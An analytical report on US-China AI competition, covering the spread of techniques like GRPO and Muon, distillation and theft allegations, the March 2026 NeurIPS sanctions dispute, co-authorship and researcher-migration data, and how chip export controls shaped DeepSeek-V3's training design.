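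The formula had been public for most of that year, so American developers probably lacked a reason to try it more than they lacked access. R1 gave them that reason. A new technique may therefore start to spread when the first impressive model uses it, rather than when the paper is published. Muon spread faster partly because the speed contest had already made it well known.

Both techniques also combine work from the two countries. Chinese researchers developed GRPO by simplifying an American method, and the version of Muon used in today's large models is an American method with Chinese corrections.

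### What papers leave out

Some of the most valuable techniques never appear in a paper. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI withheld the model's size, hardware and training method, partly for competitive reasons, and the leading American companies have mostly stayed that secretive. Chinese companies publish more, but not everything. When Moonshot AI compared its Moonlight model with Alibaba's Qwen models, it noted that the Qwen 2 and Qwen 2.5 reports don't name the optimiser, and the models' published parameters don't reveal it either.

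Secrecy also distorts the public record of who borrows from whom. A Chinese company that adopts an American method often says so in a technical report, but if OpenAI, Anthropic or Google adopts a Chinese one, outsiders may never find out. The public record therefore probably understates how much American companies learn from China.

Even a complete paper leaves out a lot of engineering. For example, Muon's central step needs the whole weight matrix, but a large cluster divides each matrix among many chips. The chips have to exchange their pieces first, and in Moonshot's published version several of them then do the same calculation. *Dion*, an April 2025 study of this problem, examines Meta's Llama 3 405B, which took about a million training steps. It compares the theoretical overhead of 0.5% with an estimated 24 seconds per step for one group of matrices, which would add up to about nine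 months over a million steps.

Companies have since trained larger models with Muon, including the 744-billion-parameter GLM-5, so their engineers must have found good ways around the problem. Someone starting from the paper would have to find them again. *Scaling Is Not Plug-and-Play*, a forum post about reproducing Moonshot's results, reports that its writer had expected scaling to mean more chips, larger models and some tuning. Instead, intuitions from small models stopped working, and communication between chips became a separate problem. This is one person's experience, but it fits the estimate in *Dion*.

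### People and rediscovery

Engineers who have run large clusters take that experience with them when they change employers. Moonshot's founder, Zhilin Yang, earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, and Keller Jordan joined OpenAI after releasing Muon. A company can forbid departing engineers to take documents, but it can hardly stop them from remembering which experiments failed. California, where many of the American companies are based, doesn't let employers enforce most agreements not to join a competitor. CNA's *Talent, not technology, is reshaping the US-China AI race* (2026) describes competition for researchers and engineers as an increasingly important part of the rivalry.

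The knowledge a person takes to a new employer is narrow, because a large laboratory divides its work among hundreds of people, and it goes out of date as methods improve. It is also most useful to a team that already has the chips and supporting software. Still, one engineer who knows how to keep a large training run stable could save a new employer months of failed attempts.

A rival can also find a technique for itself, especially once it knows that the technique works. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, and kept the details of the training method secret. Four months later DeepSeek published R1 and a description of its own method. Mark Chen, then OpenAI's chief research officer, wrote that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. It probably helped other laboratories a great deal to know that reinforcement learning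 could produce such a model, because they could focus their research on it.

Rediscovering a technique doesn't always lead to its adoption. David Carlson and colleagues evened out updates in a similar way to Muon in 2015, as did Mark Tuddenham and colleagues in 2022, but neither method caught on. Carlson's version relied on a slower calculation, and Tuddenham's performed worse than a well-tuned older optimiser in his team's own tests. No one in either country made much use of the idea until it had a fast recipe and a convincing test.

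### Finished capabilities: open models, distillation and theft

Users of an open-weight model don't have to train it themselves. The American start-up Anysphere acknowledged in 2026 that the latest product in its programming tool, Cursor, was based on an open Chinese model, according to The New Indian Express' *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models*. Anysphere gained, with the developer's consent, a capability that someone else had paid to train. It didn't need to know how the developer had trained the model, and it couldn't have worked that out from the parameters.

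Distillation, or training on a closed model's answers, can give a developer part of that model's capability. But the developer can't tell from those answers which optimiser or network design the other company used, so it still has to get its training methods another way.

American accusations against Chinese companies became more frequent in 2026. In February, OpenAI told US lawmakers that DeepSeek was using distillation to try to reproduce American models' abilities, and Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese laboratories of large campaigns against its Claude models. In April, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's chief science and technology adviser, accused entities based mainly in China of "industrial-scale" distillation. *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026) reports that in July Kratsios alleged that Moonshot had targeted Claude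 Fable 5, Anthropic's most powerful model. *Five ways the US and China clash over AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that by autumn the US government had accused half a dozen companies, including Alibaba's AI unit and Zhipu, also called Z.AI.

The public evidence is more about access to American models than about the results. *White House accuses China of copying American AI models in 'industrial-scale' campaign* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Kratsios's April memo describes tens of thousands of proxy accounts that hid users' identities, and tools for exposing proprietary information. The American companies hold the underlying records, so outsiders have little means of checking them, and these companies would gain commercially if Washington acted against Chinese competitors. Complete records could show that somebody collected millions of answers, but not how much a Chinese model improved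 as a result.

China's Foreign Ministry called the accusations groundless in April, and the Chinese embassy in Washington said that China takes intellectual property seriously. After several US agencies issued a joint advisory, the Commerce Ministry replied on 9 September that distillation is a neutral and common practice that American companies also use. It also threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies, according to Chen and Li (2026), *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, in the state-run Global Times.

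Distillation is common, as the Commerce Ministry says, and Anthropic accepts that it can be legitimate. The narrower complaint is that competitors used hidden accounts to copy models without permission, and the ministry's point doesn't answer it. Some Chinese developers probably did train on the outputs of American models, since the method costs little and several companies reported similar activity. It is unknown how much of China's progress this explains, but the published techniques in Chinese models make it implausible that distillation explains most of it.

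To settle the dispute, the two governments would have to agree on what counts as improper distillation and how to gather evidence of it. Meanwhile, the US administration wants to share warnings with American companies and look for ways to hold foreign distillers accountable, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee has unanimously backed a bill that would allow sanctions. Better detection of hidden accounts could slow distillation, but it wouldn't affect the spread of methods like Muon.

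Theft could transfer more than distillation does. A thief who copied a closed model's parameters would gain all of its capabilities at once, and stolen internal documents could reveal some of the engineering details that papers omit. In 2024, US prosecutors charged a former Google engineer with copying confidential files about its AI chips and supercomputers while secretly working with companies in China. Successful thefts may stay hidden for years, so the known cases are a poor guide to how common theft is.

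### Beijing's possible controls

China may soon impose restrictions as well. *US-China AI rivalry, part 2* (Li, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Beijing was weighing controls on model weights, training data and chip designs. Controls on weights could greatly affect American companies that build on Chinese models, as Anysphere did, because they would lose access to new versions. Controls on training data would probably have less effect, since Chinese developers seldom publish the data behind their best models.

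Neither measure would have kept GRPO in China, because American developers needed only a formula and a few pages of explanation. To hold back the next such method, Beijing would have to restrict papers too. Chinese laboratories would then lose much of the recognition they get from publishing, along with corrections from foreign users, such as the ones Moonshot gave Jordan.

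## Are American and Chinese AI researchers separating?

American and Chinese AI researchers are separating, but slowly and from a high level of contact. They have written more AI papers together than researchers from any other two countries, and most leading Chinese researchers who worked for American institutions in 2019 still do. But joint papers are only a small share of a fast-growing field, and more Chinese researchers now build their careers in China. New obstacles to contact appeared in 2026, and most available data are too old to show their effect.

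### What the two governments say and do

American officials often describe AI as a race that one country will win. The White House titled its July 2025 AI plan "Winning the Race". Chinese leaders usually sound milder. *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, quotes Xi Jinping's call to "take the lead and win advantages" in AI, but argues that China treats the technology more as a means than as an end. The difference is one of degree, since China's AI+ plan from the same summer describes AI as a new focus of international competition.

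The best-known American measure against research ties was the China Initiative, which the Justice Department ran from 2018 to 2022 to counter economic espionage. It ended up targeting mainly scholars of Chinese heritage, according to The Wire China, a magazine that covers China's economy. In January 2021, for example, prosecutors charged Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at MIT, with hiding his ties to China, but they dropped the case a year later. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) points out that many other prominent cases also collapsed. It cites a 2021 survey in which 42% of university researchers who identified as Chinese said they felt racially profiled by the US government.

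In December 2024 the United States and China renewed their 1979 science agreement for another five years. They limited it to basic research and left out AI and other sensitive technologies. The agreement mainly concerns work between government bodies, so it doesn't stop a professor in California from writing an AI paper with a colleague in Beijing.

Some members of Congress want to go much further. In January 2025 Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill, with "decoupling" in its title, to stop American companies from doing AI research in China or with Chinese companies. The SAFE Research Act would deny federal research money to scientists who had recently worked with partners tied to a "foreign adversary", a category that includes China. The House attached the act to a defence bill in September 2025, but Congress left it out of the final law that December. Supporters of the act could point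 to the House Select Committee's counts of federally funded papers with Chinese partners.

China's official goal is self-reliance, which in AI mostly means Chinese chips and software. In 2025, the authorities told leading AI founders and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, but did not ban such trips. Controls on people became much stricter in 2026. In May 2026, The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, a Bloomberg story based on unnamed sources, reported that leading AI staff at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now needed approval to travel abroad, and that officials were choosing people by their importance to the country as well as by rank. In late September, Business Standard's *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent*, also from Bloomberg, reported that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives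 needed approval too, even for short trips.

China's general rules on exit bans took effect on 15 September. They cover people the authorities consider a danger to "industrial or technological security", according to The New Indian Express's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026). Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist at the National University of Singapore, told the news agency AFP that outsiders won't know how far the rules reach until the authorities apply them.

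Chinese officials became more worried about losing technology after Meta bought Manus, an AI start-up that had moved from China to Singapore, for $2 billion. Beijing ordered Meta to undo the purchase. The travel approvals are partly meant to prevent leaks, though they are not necessarily a response to that deal, according to Bloomberg's sources. They could backfire, because engineers who want international careers now have a reason to leave China before officials consider them important.

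Travel controls can block the know-how about efficient training that engineers pass on in person, which controls on papers or chips don't target. They don't stop published formulas from spreading. The controls also make it harder for Chinese engineers to learn from Americans at conferences, so Beijing gives up some incoming knowledge to protect its own.

### The NeurIPS dispute of March 2026

The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) is one of the most important annual meetings in AI research, where researchers presented the transformer, FlashAttention and the parallel version of the delta rule. Its main track received 21,575 papers in 2025 and accepted 5,290, according to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). China overtook the United States in papers presented that year, according to The Wire China, which cites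 an analysis by AI World, a group that tracks the field. Tsinghua University contributed the most papers, followed by Google, Peking University and the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences, according to KrASIA, a business news site.

A California foundation runs NeurIPS and has to obey American sanctions law. On 23 March 2026 it published that year's handbook for authors. Under a new clause, NeurIPS would not accept or publish papers from anyone on the US government's list of Specially Designated Nationals (SDN), or from anyone it reasonably believed to represent a person or organisation on the list. The clause named only that list, but the handbook linked to a much broader database of organisations under American sanctions. The Standard's *China boycotts top AI conference after ban on papers* reports that the ban affected Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC. The Wire China adds the AI companies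 SenseTime, Megvii and CloudWalk. The rule also seemed to apply to co-authors, so a university student's paper might be rejected if a co-author worked at Huawei.

Chinese scientific bodies responded within days. On 25 March the China Computer Federation (CCF), the main professional body for computer scientists, urged Chinese researchers not to submit papers to NeurIPS or review for it, and threatened to remove the conference from its list of recommended venues. The Chinese Association of Automation called for a boycott the next day. Caixin Global (2026) reports that senior researchers resigned in protest.

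On 27 March the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), the country's largest federation of science professionals, said it would stop funding trips to NeurIPS 2026 and would not count the conference's papers as major achievements when assessing scientists. NeurIPS apologised the same day. Global Times' *Top AI conference NeurIPS issues apology for following US sanctions policy* reports that NeurIPS blamed a misunderstanding between the foundation and its lawyers and corrected the link. The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* describes uncertainty about whether the rule also stopped researchers at sanctioned institutions from reviewing and editing papers.

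The four-day reversal narrowed the rule but didn't abolish it. Most Chinese companies and universities can submit papers again. NeurIPS said it had only ever meant the SDN list, which it described as a list of drug traffickers and terrorist groups. The state-run newspaper Global Times wrote that 873 Chinese entities were under the sanctions in question, but it is unclear whether that number refers to the SDN list or the wider database.

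CAST kept its measures in place after the apology. Their direct effect is fairly small, because CAST refuses to credit the papers only in its own assessments, and the specialist societies can still judge a paper's academic value. The indirect effect may be larger. A Chinese scientist who has helped to run the review process told The Wire China that many of his colleagues would not submit because they feared a NeurIPS paper would look "politically incorrect" and harm their careers. CAST and other national bodies have also asked the organisers of Chinese AI conferences how to make them more competitive. Stronger Chinese conferences might eventually draw good work away from NeurIPS even without a boycott.

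It is too early to say whether the boycott worked. Papers were due in May, but NeurIPS does not seem to have published the number of submissions from each country. The conference runs from 6 to 12 December in Sydney, with smaller official sites in Atlanta and Paris (NeurIPS, 2026), so nobody yet knows how many Chinese researchers will attend. Sydney is easier to reach for those who can't get an American visa, but leading staff at companies such as DeepSeek would presumably still need Beijing's approval to go.

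The CCF lowered its rating of IJCAI, another large conference, before the 2026 meeting, but Chinese researchers still submitted more papers than those of any other country, according to Leiphone's *IJCAI 2026 复盘局* (in Chinese). Visa problems kept many of them from attending. If NeurIPS follows this pattern, border rules will reduce attendance more than official disapproval reduces submissions. The comparison is loose, because a lower rating is a much weaker signal than a public call for a boycott.

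### How many papers they still write together

WIRED magazine found that 141 of the 5,290 papers at NeurIPS 2025 had authors at both American and Chinese institutions. In 2024, 134 of 4,497 did. The number of joint papers rose slightly, but their share fell from 3.0% to 2.7%.

Neither change is good evidence of a trend. If the 2024 share had held, NeurIPS 2025 would have had about 158 joint papers, and a shortfall of 17 could easily be chance. The totals for the two years may also not be comparable. The 2025 total of 5,290 covers only the main track, while the 2024 total of 4,497 appears to include about 460 papers from a separate track for datasets and benchmarks. WIRED's count is still good evidence that joint work continued at around 3% of papers.

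Some researchers have a bleaker impression. Ren Mengye of New York University, the conference's communications chair in 2025, told The Wire China that he had seen "very few, if any" collaborations between the two countries. He added that people worry about whether they should even give a talk at a Chinese university. The count shows that some collaborations exist, but 3% is low for the two countries that produce the most AI research.

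The National's *Chart of the week* (2025), using Georgetown University data, reports that American and Chinese researchers wrote more than 46,000 AI papers together over about a decade. Chinese researchers wrote far fewer with colleagues in the United Kingdom or Australia. Japanese government analysts found that joint American and Chinese research across all the sciences fell by 5% in 2021, although international research in general grew. Joint AI papers still rose by about 3% that year, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown, but they grew more slowly than in earlier years and more slowly than the field as a whole.

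Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel (2026), in *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research*, asked whether the United States and China work together as much as expected for their size. They collected about two million AI papers published between 1990 and 2021 and, for each year, built a network in which countries are linked by the number of papers they wrote together. They then generated 500 random networks for the same year. Each country keeps, on average, its number of partner countries and its total number of joint papers, but its partners are otherwise random.

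A simpler model of this kind shows how the expected number behaves. If country A has a joint papers with foreign partners, country B has b, and the totals of all countries add up to T, then chance alone would give A and B roughly

expected joint papers = a × b / T.

If a and b both triple while T doubles, the expected number rises by a factor of 3 × 3 / 2, or 4.5. So when two countries grow much faster than the rest, their joint work must grow even faster to match the expected number.

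The United States and China have published more joint AI papers than any other pair of countries every year since 2008. The number rose steadily until 2021, but the expected number was larger and rose faster. The same was true of citations between the two countries, which Gallo and colleagues use as a measure of knowledge exchange. The gap between the actual and expected numbers widened over the whole period from 2000 to 2021.

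To judge how unusual a link is, the team calculated

z = (observed number − expected number) / standard deviation in the random networks.

A z above 2 means two countries work together much more than chance predicts. Between 2017 and 2021, the United States had 46 partners at that level and China had 17, but neither was among the other's. This method is better at detecting unusually strong links than unusually weak ones. For a large pair, the standard deviation in these random networks is about as large as the expected number, so even if such a pair had no joint papers, its z would be only about −1. Gallo and colleagues repeated the analysis with a correction for this excess variation, and the gap between the United States and China became clearer. A different way of shuffling the links also supported the main results.

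They interpret the gap as a sign that the two countries are holding back. That may be true of recent years, but it doesn't explain the whole gap, which was already growing in the 2000s, when American universities were opening joint programmes in China and long before the China Initiative. The most productive countries of the European Union have also been drifting apart by the same measure, and political rivalry can hardly be the reason. Large research nations may find more of the partners they need at home, in which case politics could have widened a gap that would have existed anyway.

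In the same data, the United Kingdom and Germany moved closer to the United States and further from China. France, Italy, Canada, Japan, the Netherlands and Israel moved closer to both, while India, Singapore, South Korea, Taiwan and Poland moved towards China and away from the United States. These shifts affect how techniques spread, because a method can reach American researchers through a French or Canadian laboratory that works with both sides.

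### The peak in 2019 and the effect of investigations

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a longer period, 2000 to 2025, using 1.4 million publications from the Web of Science, a database of academic journals and conference papers. They divide this period into four phases. Western countries led the research network until 2009, China rose to become a second centre between 2010 and 2016, collaboration peaked between 2017 and 2021, and the network then began to split in two. Marina Zhang told The Wire China that the partnership between China and the United States peaked in 2019.

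Zhang's 2019 peak seems to conflict with the rising numbers that ETO and Gallo and colleagues found for 2021. If the peak refers to the share of papers, there is no conflict. If it refers to the number of papers, the results probably differ because the databases do. OpenAlex, which Gallo and colleagues used, includes many more publications than the Web of Science, and each study defines "AI" differently. The exact year of the peak is therefore uncertain, but a change of direction around 2019 to 2021 is plausible.

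At about that time, the China Initiative was at its height, the United States had tightened visas for Chinese students, and in early 2020 both countries closed their borders to many travellers because of Covid-19. In late 2025, the number of daily flights between the two countries was still below 30% of its pre-pandemic level. A graph of joint papers can't separate the effects of these events.

Studies that compare groups of researchers are more informative. Aghion, Antonin and colleagues (2023), in *Does Chinese Research Hinge on US Coauthors?*, found that Chinese researchers who had worked with Americans before the China Initiative turned away from American co-authors afterwards, and the quality of their papers fell. Jia, Roberts and colleagues (2024) studied related investigations by the National Institutes of Health, which funds American medical research. They found that American scientists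 with earlier partners in China fell behind comparable scientists whose partners were in other countries.

This is fairly good evidence that investigations reduced joint work and harmed research on both sides. But neither study is specifically about AI, and the second is about medicine, where researchers depend much more on federal grants than AI researchers do. AI researchers can often move to a company instead, and they share most of their results as free papers and code. The effect on AI was probably in the same direction, but its size is unknown.

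Losing a joint paper may also matter more than losing an average one. AlShebli, Memon and colleagues found in *China and the U.S. produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together* that joint papers have more impact than papers from either country alone. This could be partly because stronger researchers are more likely to find foreign partners. In that case, a ban on joint work would reduce impact by less than the gap between joint and single-country papers, because the same people would still write good papers at home.

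### Why the results conflict less than they seem

The same figures can support three different headlines. The table shows an invented field in which, as in the example above, the two countries' international papers triple and the world total of international papers doubles.

| | Year 1 | Year 10 |
|---|---|---|
| All AI papers | 10,000 | 30,000 |
| Joint papers by the two countries | 300 | 600 |
| Joint papers as a share of all papers | 3% | 2% |
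| Joint papers expected by chance | 400 | 1,800 |
| Joint papers as a share of the expected number | 75% | 33% |

The number of joint papers has doubled, but their share of the field's papers has fallen by a third, and collaboration is less than half as strong as chance would predict. The number best measures how much contact there is, and the share best measures how much the field as a whole depends on that contact. The comparison with chance shows whether researchers in the two countries prefer other partners, or no foreign partner at all.

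China's growing research output has put downward pressure on the share of papers written jointly by American and Chinese researchers. The Association for Computing Machinery, a large computer science publisher, brought out about 40,000 articles in 2025. The corresponding author was based in China for 40% of them, double the 2020 figure. Many of these articles come from Chinese teams without foreign members, so the joint share can fall even if no one has ended a partnership.

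Co-authorship data also classify researchers by where they work, not where they come from. A paper by five researchers from Beijing who all work at Stanford counts as purely American. If one returns to China and keeps writing with the other four, their next paper counts as joint. If many Chinese researchers left American laboratories, the number of joint papers could therefore rise for a few years.

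The largest omission from counts of joint papers is reuse, such as when an engineer downloads a model, copies a training recipe or reads a technical report. Moonshot AI adopted Muon, and American developers adopted GRPO, without needing a joint paper. Citations capture more of this exchange, and Gallo and colleagues found that citations between the two countries were still rising in 2021. But citation counts also miss the many company engineers who use a method without publishing a paper.

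### Who moved and who stayed

Chinese researchers have not so far left the United States in the large numbers predicted, at least at the top of the field. Sheehan and Zhuang of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace followed up an earlier study of authors at NeurIPS 2019. That study had picked 175 of the 1,428 accepted papers at random and traced the careers of their 675 authors. One hundred of those authors had earned their first degree in China and were studying or working at American institutions in 2019.

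Six years later, 87 of the 100 were still at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese ones, and three were elsewhere. Of the 87, 41 worked for companies, 40 were professors, and six were doctoral students or held temporary research posts. In the past, about 90% of Chinese students who came to the United States for a doctorate stayed long term, so 87% is close to normal.

With a sample of 100, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 79% to 92%. The study also classifies companies by where they are headquartered, so a researcher at Microsoft's Beijing laboratory may count as having stayed at an American institution. The number who live in the United States could therefore be a little lower than 87.

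The ten who went to China have had a lot of influence for such a small group. Two founded start-ups, two took senior posts at large technology companies, and five became professors at leading universities. One of the ten is Zhilin Yang, whose company Moonshot AI made Muon work in large models. So a country can keep almost all its foreign researchers and still lose the one who builds its strongest competitor. American developers have also gained from his departure, since many American start-ups now build on Moonshot's open models.

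A study of people who were already in the United States in 2019 can't show whether new ones are still coming. The Paulson Institute, which did the original study, repeated it with authors from NeurIPS 2022:

| | NeurIPS 2019 | NeurIPS 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Authors with a first degree from China | 29% | nearly half |
| Authors at American institutions | 59% | 42% |
| Authors at Chinese institutions | 11% | 28% |
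| Authors at American institutions who had a first degree from China | 27% | 38% |

These figures allow a rough estimate of where Chinese-trained researchers were working. In 2019, 59% of authors were at American institutions and 27% of that group had studied in China, which is about 16% of all authors. In 2022, the figures were 42% and 38%, which again gives about 16%. But the share of all authors who had trained in China grew from 29% to nearly half, so the proportion of them at American institutions fell from 56% to about a third.

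If this estimate is right, the change came mainly from growth within China, and the United States did not lose many of the Chinese researchers it already had. It became more dependent on Chinese researchers, whose share of authors working in the United States rose from 27% to 38%. However, the evidence is limited to two years of one conference, and pandemic travel rules may have kept some students in China who would otherwise have left.

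Recent reports suggest fewer good Chinese students are applying to American universities. A computer science professor at a leading American public university told The Wire China that he now finds it very hard to get any applicants from Tsinghua or Peking University, though this is only one person's experience. Some of these students may fear American visa rules, and others may have better options at home, where companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba now train models close to the frontier.

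Few AI researchers move from the United States to China. For every 30 Chinese researchers working on AI in the United States in 2025, only one researcher in China had come from the United States, according to The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026), which first appeared in the New York Times. Over the past two years, China has tried to change this with a new visa for scientists and generous research grants, while the Trump administration has made it harder for American companies to hire foreigners. The ratio shows that the United States still draws on talent from both countries, while China relies almost entirely on its own. Because it mostly reflects decades of earlier migration, it doesn't measure how many Chinese researchers went home in 2025.

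### Where the talk of decoupling goes too far

Up to 2025, American and Chinese researchers were still writing papers together, and American companies and universities still employed many of the best graduates of Chinese universities. China's most efficient models also used American methods, and American developers used Chinese ones. Politicians and commentators therefore go too far when they describe two separate research worlds, or propose laws to create them as if few ties remained. A complete break would do both countries great harm, although neither depends on the other for most of its papers.

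Some warnings about separation are better founded. By 2021, the gap between actual and expected collaboration had been widening for two decades, and Zhang and colleagues see a split from 2022 onwards. Fear also discourages some people from cooperating even when no rule forbids it. Lists of sanctions and cancelled grants don't include a professor who turns down an invitation to Shanghai or a student who doesn't apply to an American university. Such decisions are hard to reverse because they shape whom people know for the rest of their careers.

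The events of 2026 could speed up the change, but the studies of co-authorship and migration end before them. Researchers had finished the work behind the NeurIPS 2025 papers by the spring of that year, a year before Bloomberg reported the travel approvals. Joint papers can also keep appearing for a while after contact becomes harder, because colleagues finish projects they have already started. A steady number of joint papers in 2026 would therefore not prove that the new restrictions were harmless.

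Losing personal contact matters less for training methods than it would in a field that depends on shared laboratories or rare materials. If the two communities keep drifting apart, the same ideas will probably still reach both countries, but researchers will share less of the practical skill that papers leave out, so each country will use more compute and time repeating the other's mistakes.

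## Did chip export controls make Chinese developers more efficient?

American export controls on AI chips probably influenced how some Chinese developers save compute, but there is little evidence that the controls caused most of the savings. The main test case is DeepSeek-V3, a 2024 model trained on chips that Nvidia had slowed down to comply with American rules. DeepSeek designed parts of the model around those chips, but the methods that saved the most compute would have appealed to any developer. No one seems to have directly measured how the controls affected training efficiency.

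### The controls from 2022 to 2026

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the tools for making them. According to AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI*, American officials had seen that larger training runs produced better models and wanted to limit China's access to the hardware. The rule covered chips that combined high computing performance with fast links to other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of its H100 for the Chinese market. The H800 calculated as fast as the H100 in AI work, but its links ran at 400 gigabytes a second instead of 900.

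Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* explains that in October 2023 BIS replaced its test of link speed with one of performance density, which is computing performance relative to the chip's size. That ended legal sales of the H800 to China. RAND's commentary *DeepSeek's Lesson* (Ashley Lin and Lennart Heim, 2025) reports that the Commerce Department noticed its mistake within a month of the first rule but didn't correct it until October 2023, which gave Chinese companies time to stockpile. Nvidia could still sell them the H20, but the H100 has 6.7 times its computing performance.

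In December 2024 BIS added high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need to run models quickly, to its export controls, according to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024). A month later the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips, but the Trump administration never enforced it. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* reports that in May 2025 BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips could violate American export rules. Washington required licences for the H20, one of Nvidia's weaker chips, in 2025 and later began allowing some sales under conditions, according to The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire*.

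Chinese companies had been renting Nvidia chips in foreign data centres for years. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, an early 2025 podcast, the chip analyst Dylan Patel named ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, as a top customer of several cloud companies, including Oracle and Google. On 16 November 2026 BIS released its latest rule, which covers these rentals and took effect three days later. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the centre will give Chinese companies access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance".

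A chip's total processing performance is its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its total processing performance is about 15,800. The limit is therefore about 750 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives the same figure.

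Customers that train or supply models for Chinese companies also count towards the limit, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026) says that data centres already over the limit have 90 days to get a licence. BIS will decide each application separately, so the rule isn't a complete ban.

### What it took to train DeepSeek-V3

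V3 is a mixture-of-experts model. Most of its layers contain many small networks, called experts, and the model uses only a few of them for each token. It has 671 billion parameters in total but uses 37 billion for any one token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. With the usual formula, which here counts only the active parameters, the training compute was

6 × 37e9 × 14.8e12 ≈ 3.3e24 FLOP.

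A version of DeepSeek-V3 that used all 671 billion parameters for every token would have needed 18 times as much computation, though it would probably also have been better. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), written by DeepSeek's own engineers, gives a slightly higher figure of 250 billion operations per token, or 3.7e24 FLOP in total. It gives 2,448 billion operations per token for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which uses all its parameters for every token.

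The widely cited $5.6 million cost of training DeepSeek-V3 comes from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*. Pre-training took 2.664 million chip-hours, or 54 days on 2,048 H800 chips. Adapting the model to longer texts took another 119,000 chip-hours and post-training took 5,000, for a total of 2.788 million. DeepSeek multiplied this total by an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour to get $5.576 million.

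According to DeepSeek's report, the $5.6 million figure leaves out earlier research and test runs. It also excludes salaries, because it is based only on chip-hours. DeepSeek's total spending was much higher. Dario Amodei, who heads the American developer Anthropic, cites reports that DeepSeek had 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, worth about $1 billion, though he could not confirm them. Comparing $5.6 million with an American company's annual budget is therefore misleading. A fairer comparison is with the training cost of a single American model, such as Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Amodei puts that cost at a few tens of millions of dollars in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*.

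DeepSeek's V3 was cheap to train mainly because it needed few operations, not because DeepSeek got an unusual amount of work out of each chip. Dividing 3.3e24 FLOP by the pre-training chip-hours gives about 340 trillion operations a second per chip, roughly a third of the H800's peak speed with 16-bit numbers.

### Which design choices answered the slower links

DeepSeek's cluster had 256 machines with eight H800s each. Chips in the same machine exchange data at about 160 gigabytes a second in practice over NVLink, the connection that Nvidia had slowed down. Each chip also has a network connection to other machines of about 40 gigabytes a second.

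DeepSeek avoided tensor parallelism when training V3, the choice that most clearly followed from the controls. In this common technique, several chips share each large multiplication and constantly exchange partial results, which takes too long over a slow NVLink connection. To train without it, DeepSeek reduced its memory use.

Mixture-of-experts models require extra communication because their experts sit on different chips. V3 spreads the 256 experts in each mixture-of-experts layer over eight machines and sends every token to eight experts. If those experts were all on different machines, the token would have to cross the slow network between machines eight times. DeepSeek therefore limits each token to four machines. The token crosses the network once per machine, then travels over NVLink to the right chips inside. If every crossing takes the same time, this limit halves the maximum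 network time.

This limit on machines saves traffic on the network between machines, which Nvidia had not slowed down for China, although the limit is often described as a response to the controls. NVLink is about four times as fast as that network on the H800 and would be about nine times as fast on an H100. It would therefore make even more sense on an H100 to send a token across the network once and then use NVLink to pass it between chips in the same machine.

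DeepSeek also had V3's chips exchange data and calculate at the same time, because the two tasks took about equally long. Its scheduling method, DualPipe, feeds small batches of text into the model from both ends, so that a chip can calculate for one batch while it transfers data for another. If each task takes one second, a step then takes little more than one second instead of two. The drawback is that up to 20 of the processors on each chip handle data traffic instead of training. A developer with faster links would gain less from DualPipe but would still want it.

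The last of these choices was to do most of the arithmetic with 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers. In theory this doubles the speed of calculation, and it halves the amount of data that chips send to the experts. But 8-bit numbers are less precise, and one very large number in a table can force a coarse scale on all the others, which rounds small values to zero. To limit this, DeepSeek uses a separate scale for each group of 128 values and each block of 128 × 128 parameters. In tests on two smaller models, the training error stayed within 0.25% of the 16-bit result. Nvidia had built 8-bit arithmetic into this generation of chips for all its customers, so DeepSeek would have had good reason to use it on H100s too.

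| Design choice | What DeepSeek gained | Would a developer with H100s want it? |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts | Far fewer operations per token | Yes |
| Compressed attention memory | 70 kilobytes stored per token, against 516 for Llama 3.1 405B | Yes, mainly to cut running costs |
| 8-bit arithmetic | Faster calculation and less data to send | Yes |
| At most four machines per token | Less traffic between machines | Yes |
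| Overlapped communication | Less waiting | Yes, but the gain would be smaller |
| No tensor parallelism | Less traffic over NVLink | Often not |

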